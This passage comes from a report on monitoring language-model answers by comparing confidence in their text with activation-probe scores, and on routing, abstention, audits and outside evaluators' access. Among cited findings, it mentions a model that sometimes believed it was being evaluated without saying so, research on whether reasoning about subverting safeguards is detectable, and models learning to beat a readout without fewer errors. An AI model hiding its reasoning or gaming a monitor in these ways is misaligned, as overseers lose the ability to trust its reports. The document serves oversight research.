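| Varies, high probability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Varies, low probability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats, low probability | No | Yes | Yes |
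| Repeats, high probability | No | No | Yes |

The judge is a language model from another developer, so it is less likely to have learned the same false facts. On trivia, the best version of each check had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.63 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chauhan attributes the drop to repeated, high-probability errors making up a larger share of the stronger models' errors. If that is right, resampling will settle fewer disagreements as models improve.

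All three checks performed near chance on questions that have no answer, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.59. A probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B was also at chance, and one on a middle layer found only a weak signal. An overseer should not rely on agreement between text and probe, then, when the question itself may be faulty.

### Hesitant text and a high probe score

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
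|---|---|---|
| The model hedges by habit | Count hedges in graded answers | It hedges about as often when it is right |
| The model settled early but kept deliberating in the text | Forced answering at several points | It gives the same answer from early on |
| The text identifies a real problem that the probe misses | Check the step in question | The step is wrong |
| The question resembles easy ones in the probe's training data | Grade a sample of similar questions | The probe gives high scores to many wrong answers |

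For some models, habitual hedging is common enough to be the default explanation for low stated confidence. In the persuasion test of *Not One Belief*, Qwen2.5-7B's average stated confidence was about 0.3 below its accuracy. Stated confidence can also be low because the model is not ready to commit to an answer, which Kumaran found to be distinct from whether the answer is correct.

If a model's reasoning is full of doubts but it chooses option B wherever the reasoning is cut off and it is forced to answer, the doubts probably had little influence on its choice. They may still be justified, so a text reader that can check the disputed step is more useful than further evidence that the model is committed to B. The probe is less trustworthy if the text points to one bad step, because probes miss many traces ruined by a single step.

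Ghosh and colleagues counted both kinds of disagreement in their October 2026 study of small Qwen2.5 models. They compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers, not with a probe's score. They first rescaled stated confidence to match the observed share of correct answers, then split both measures into low and high at 0.5. Of 831 answers, 90 had low stated confidence and high agreement, which they call "excessive hedging", and 9 had high stated confidence and low agreement, which they call "performative certainty".

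Ghosh and colleagues call the ten-to-one ratio of excessive hedging to performative certainty largely an artefact of the cut-off, so it isn't strong evidence that the models hedge too much. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the rescaled confidence never went above 0.5, so hardly any answer could count as certain. The models got only about 28 per cent of such questions right. A model could have called itself "fairly confident" and still been counted as hedging, because rescaling lowered its confidence score. All 90 cases of excessive hedging came from two of the combinations, and all 9 cases of performative certainty came from one.

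Without the cut-off, stated confidence and sampling agreement differed by only −0.006 on average. Ghosh and colleagues predicted that features of the question would determine the type of disagreement and that the pattern would recur across models and datasets, but they report that the data do not support this.

Pooling easy and hard datasets can also produce agreement that mostly reflects differences in difficulty. In this study, raw stated confidence had a correlation of 0.086 with the score of a probe that predicted whether sampled answers would vary. After Ghosh and colleagues rescaled the signals separately for each combination, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83, mostly because some combinations were much harder than others. An overseer should therefore count disagreements within one kind of task at a time, using cut-offs chosen on graded answers.

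### Why disagreement alone does not show deception

When a model's text is confident but a probe trained on graded answers gives a low score, the model's hidden states resemble those that tend to accompany errors. Such states can reflect a hard question or a fact the model only partly learned. The score doesn't show that the model represents its answer as false, or that it gives the answer in order to make someone believe it, and deception in the ordinary sense requires both.

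Disagreement is also normal when a reasonably good probe is used on a model that always sounds confident. Cacioli reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Probes have an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. Nearly every error such a probe catches will therefore come with confident text. If disagreement showed deception, these models would be deceiving users in almost every mistake the probe caught, including mistakes about trivia.

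Some papers use words like "dishonest" in a weaker sense. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues call an error "dishonest" when the model's answer conflicts with its internal knowledge. The Arctic fox answer counts as dishonest under that definition, even though the prompt asked for the truth and gave the model no reason to mislead anyone.

A model may be deceptive even when its text and activations agree. A probe trained on ordinary mistakes may rate a deliberate falsehood as likely to be correct when the model knows the subject well, because the model's hidden states resemble those for questions it usually gets right.

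Better evidence would come from matched prompts that differ only in whether a false answer would benefit the model. Across many questions, the model would have to answer correctly when a false answer brought no benefit and incorrectly when it did. A single switch from right to wrong is not enough, because harmless changes to a prompt also cause such switches.

### Abstention, routing and audit

Suppose the two readouts in the worked example make independent errors, and the overseer withholds every answer that meets some rule.

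| Rule | Answers withheld | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the answer | 90 | 72 | 128 of 910 (14%) |
| The probe flags it | 240 | 120 | 80 of 760 (11%) |
| Either flags it | 390 | 168 | 32 of 610 (5%) |

An overseer who withholds every answer that either readout flags will catch most of the errors, but will also withhold 222 right answers. When the readouts disagree, the answer has a 32 per cent chance of being wrong, so withholding it is better if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good (0.68/0.32 = 2.1). A medical service might withhold these answers, but a trivia app would probably show them.

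The overseer can save money by running the probe on every answer and sending only some of them to a more expensive text reader. In the example, the text reader would read the 240 answers that the probe flagged instead of all 1,000, but 80 wrong answers would never reach it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* instead forwards the cases where the probe is least certain. In that paper, combining the probe with a text monitor worked better than the probe alone, even with some text monitors that were weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two made different errors.

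That study was about detecting high-stakes conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detecting misuse, describes earlier work in which a similar cascade kept most of a text classifier's performance while using little more compute than a probe. It may be harder to build a cascade that predicts correctness, because a text classifier that can recognise a dangerous request may still be unable to solve a difficult problem.

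*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) measured this difficulty with language models as verifiers. A fixed verifier accepted 12 per cent of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 55 per cent of those from a model with 14 billion. Replacing the verifier with a frontier model reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to about 5 per cent on hard maths problems. However, the stronger verifier rejected 46 per cent of all answers when only 39 per cent were wrong, so it rejected roughly one right answer in seven.

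A system that forwards nearly everything for review will look reliable but save little work. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a system's workload and cost along with its success rate. It also treats a claim that nobody could verify as unknown, never as supported. The same rule suits a claim on which the two readouts disagree, because a high score from one does not cancel a warning from the other.

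Ghosh and colleagues advise against routing answers on stated confidence alone. In their tests, agreement among ten samples had the best Brier score (0.147, against 0.152 for the probe and 0.171 for stated confidence). But sampling takes about ten times as much compute as a single answer, so it makes more sense as a check on disputed answers than as a first screen.

In an audit, the aim is to learn how the readouts fail, so the auditor can examine each case more closely. Grading 100 randomly chosen disagreements would estimate their error rate to within about 9 percentage points. The auditor should also grade some answers that neither readout flagged. In the example, the unflagged answers include 32 errors that no study of disagreements would find. Grading samples from each group also lets the auditor measure whether the readouts are independent instead of assuming it, and this measurement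 is more informative than either readout's AUROC. Training a model against either readout can weaken that readout as evidence, because the model may learn to score well without making fewer mistakes.

### Who can read the activations

Outsiders generally cannot probe the strongest commercial models, but a few received broader access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Such access could include activations, but the announcement describes its purpose as assessing risk in general, not reading activations specifically.

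OpenAI's arrangement gives clearer evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that Goodfire's researchers will "analyze model internals". Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings.

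The other assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will examine, among other things, whether reasoning about subverting safeguards would be detectable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the assessors' access is very narrow and falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

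Even assessors with extensive access may be unable to publish what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That assessment was about the pace of AI research, but if a developer applied similar limits to a disagreement between text and activations, the public would have to accept the assessor's verdict without seeing the probe's scores or the data behind them.

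### The case for text and the case for probes

The best argument for relying on text is that more people can check it. A user, a regulator or a rival laboratory can read the same trace and dispute a particular step. In the trace for 17 × 24, for example, a reader can point to the faulty sum, whereas a probe score of 0.3 includes no steps to examine.

The written reasons may not be what determined the answer. This matters a great deal when an overseer wants to know why the model gave that answer, but less when the overseer wants to know whether the answer is correct. An addition error in the text is still an error even if the model didn't rely on it. The case for checking the text is weaker when the developer shows only a summary of the trace, or when the text contains nothing to check, as with a bare claim about an obscure date.

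Probes take little compute, and an overseer can use them before the model states an answer. In *Knowing Without Naming*, a probe could predict failure before the model generated anything, while the model's own rating from 0 to 100 did no better than chance. An early warning lets an overseer send the question to a stronger model before the first one generates a long trace. But because the warning comes before the attempt, it can only reflect the question.

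The case for probes is stronger if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings are reasons to develop activation readouts, but they don't show that current probes would catch what a model leaves out of its text.

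Activations may also provide something closer to reasons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with other methods. An overseer who used such a description to explain a disagreement would need to do the same.
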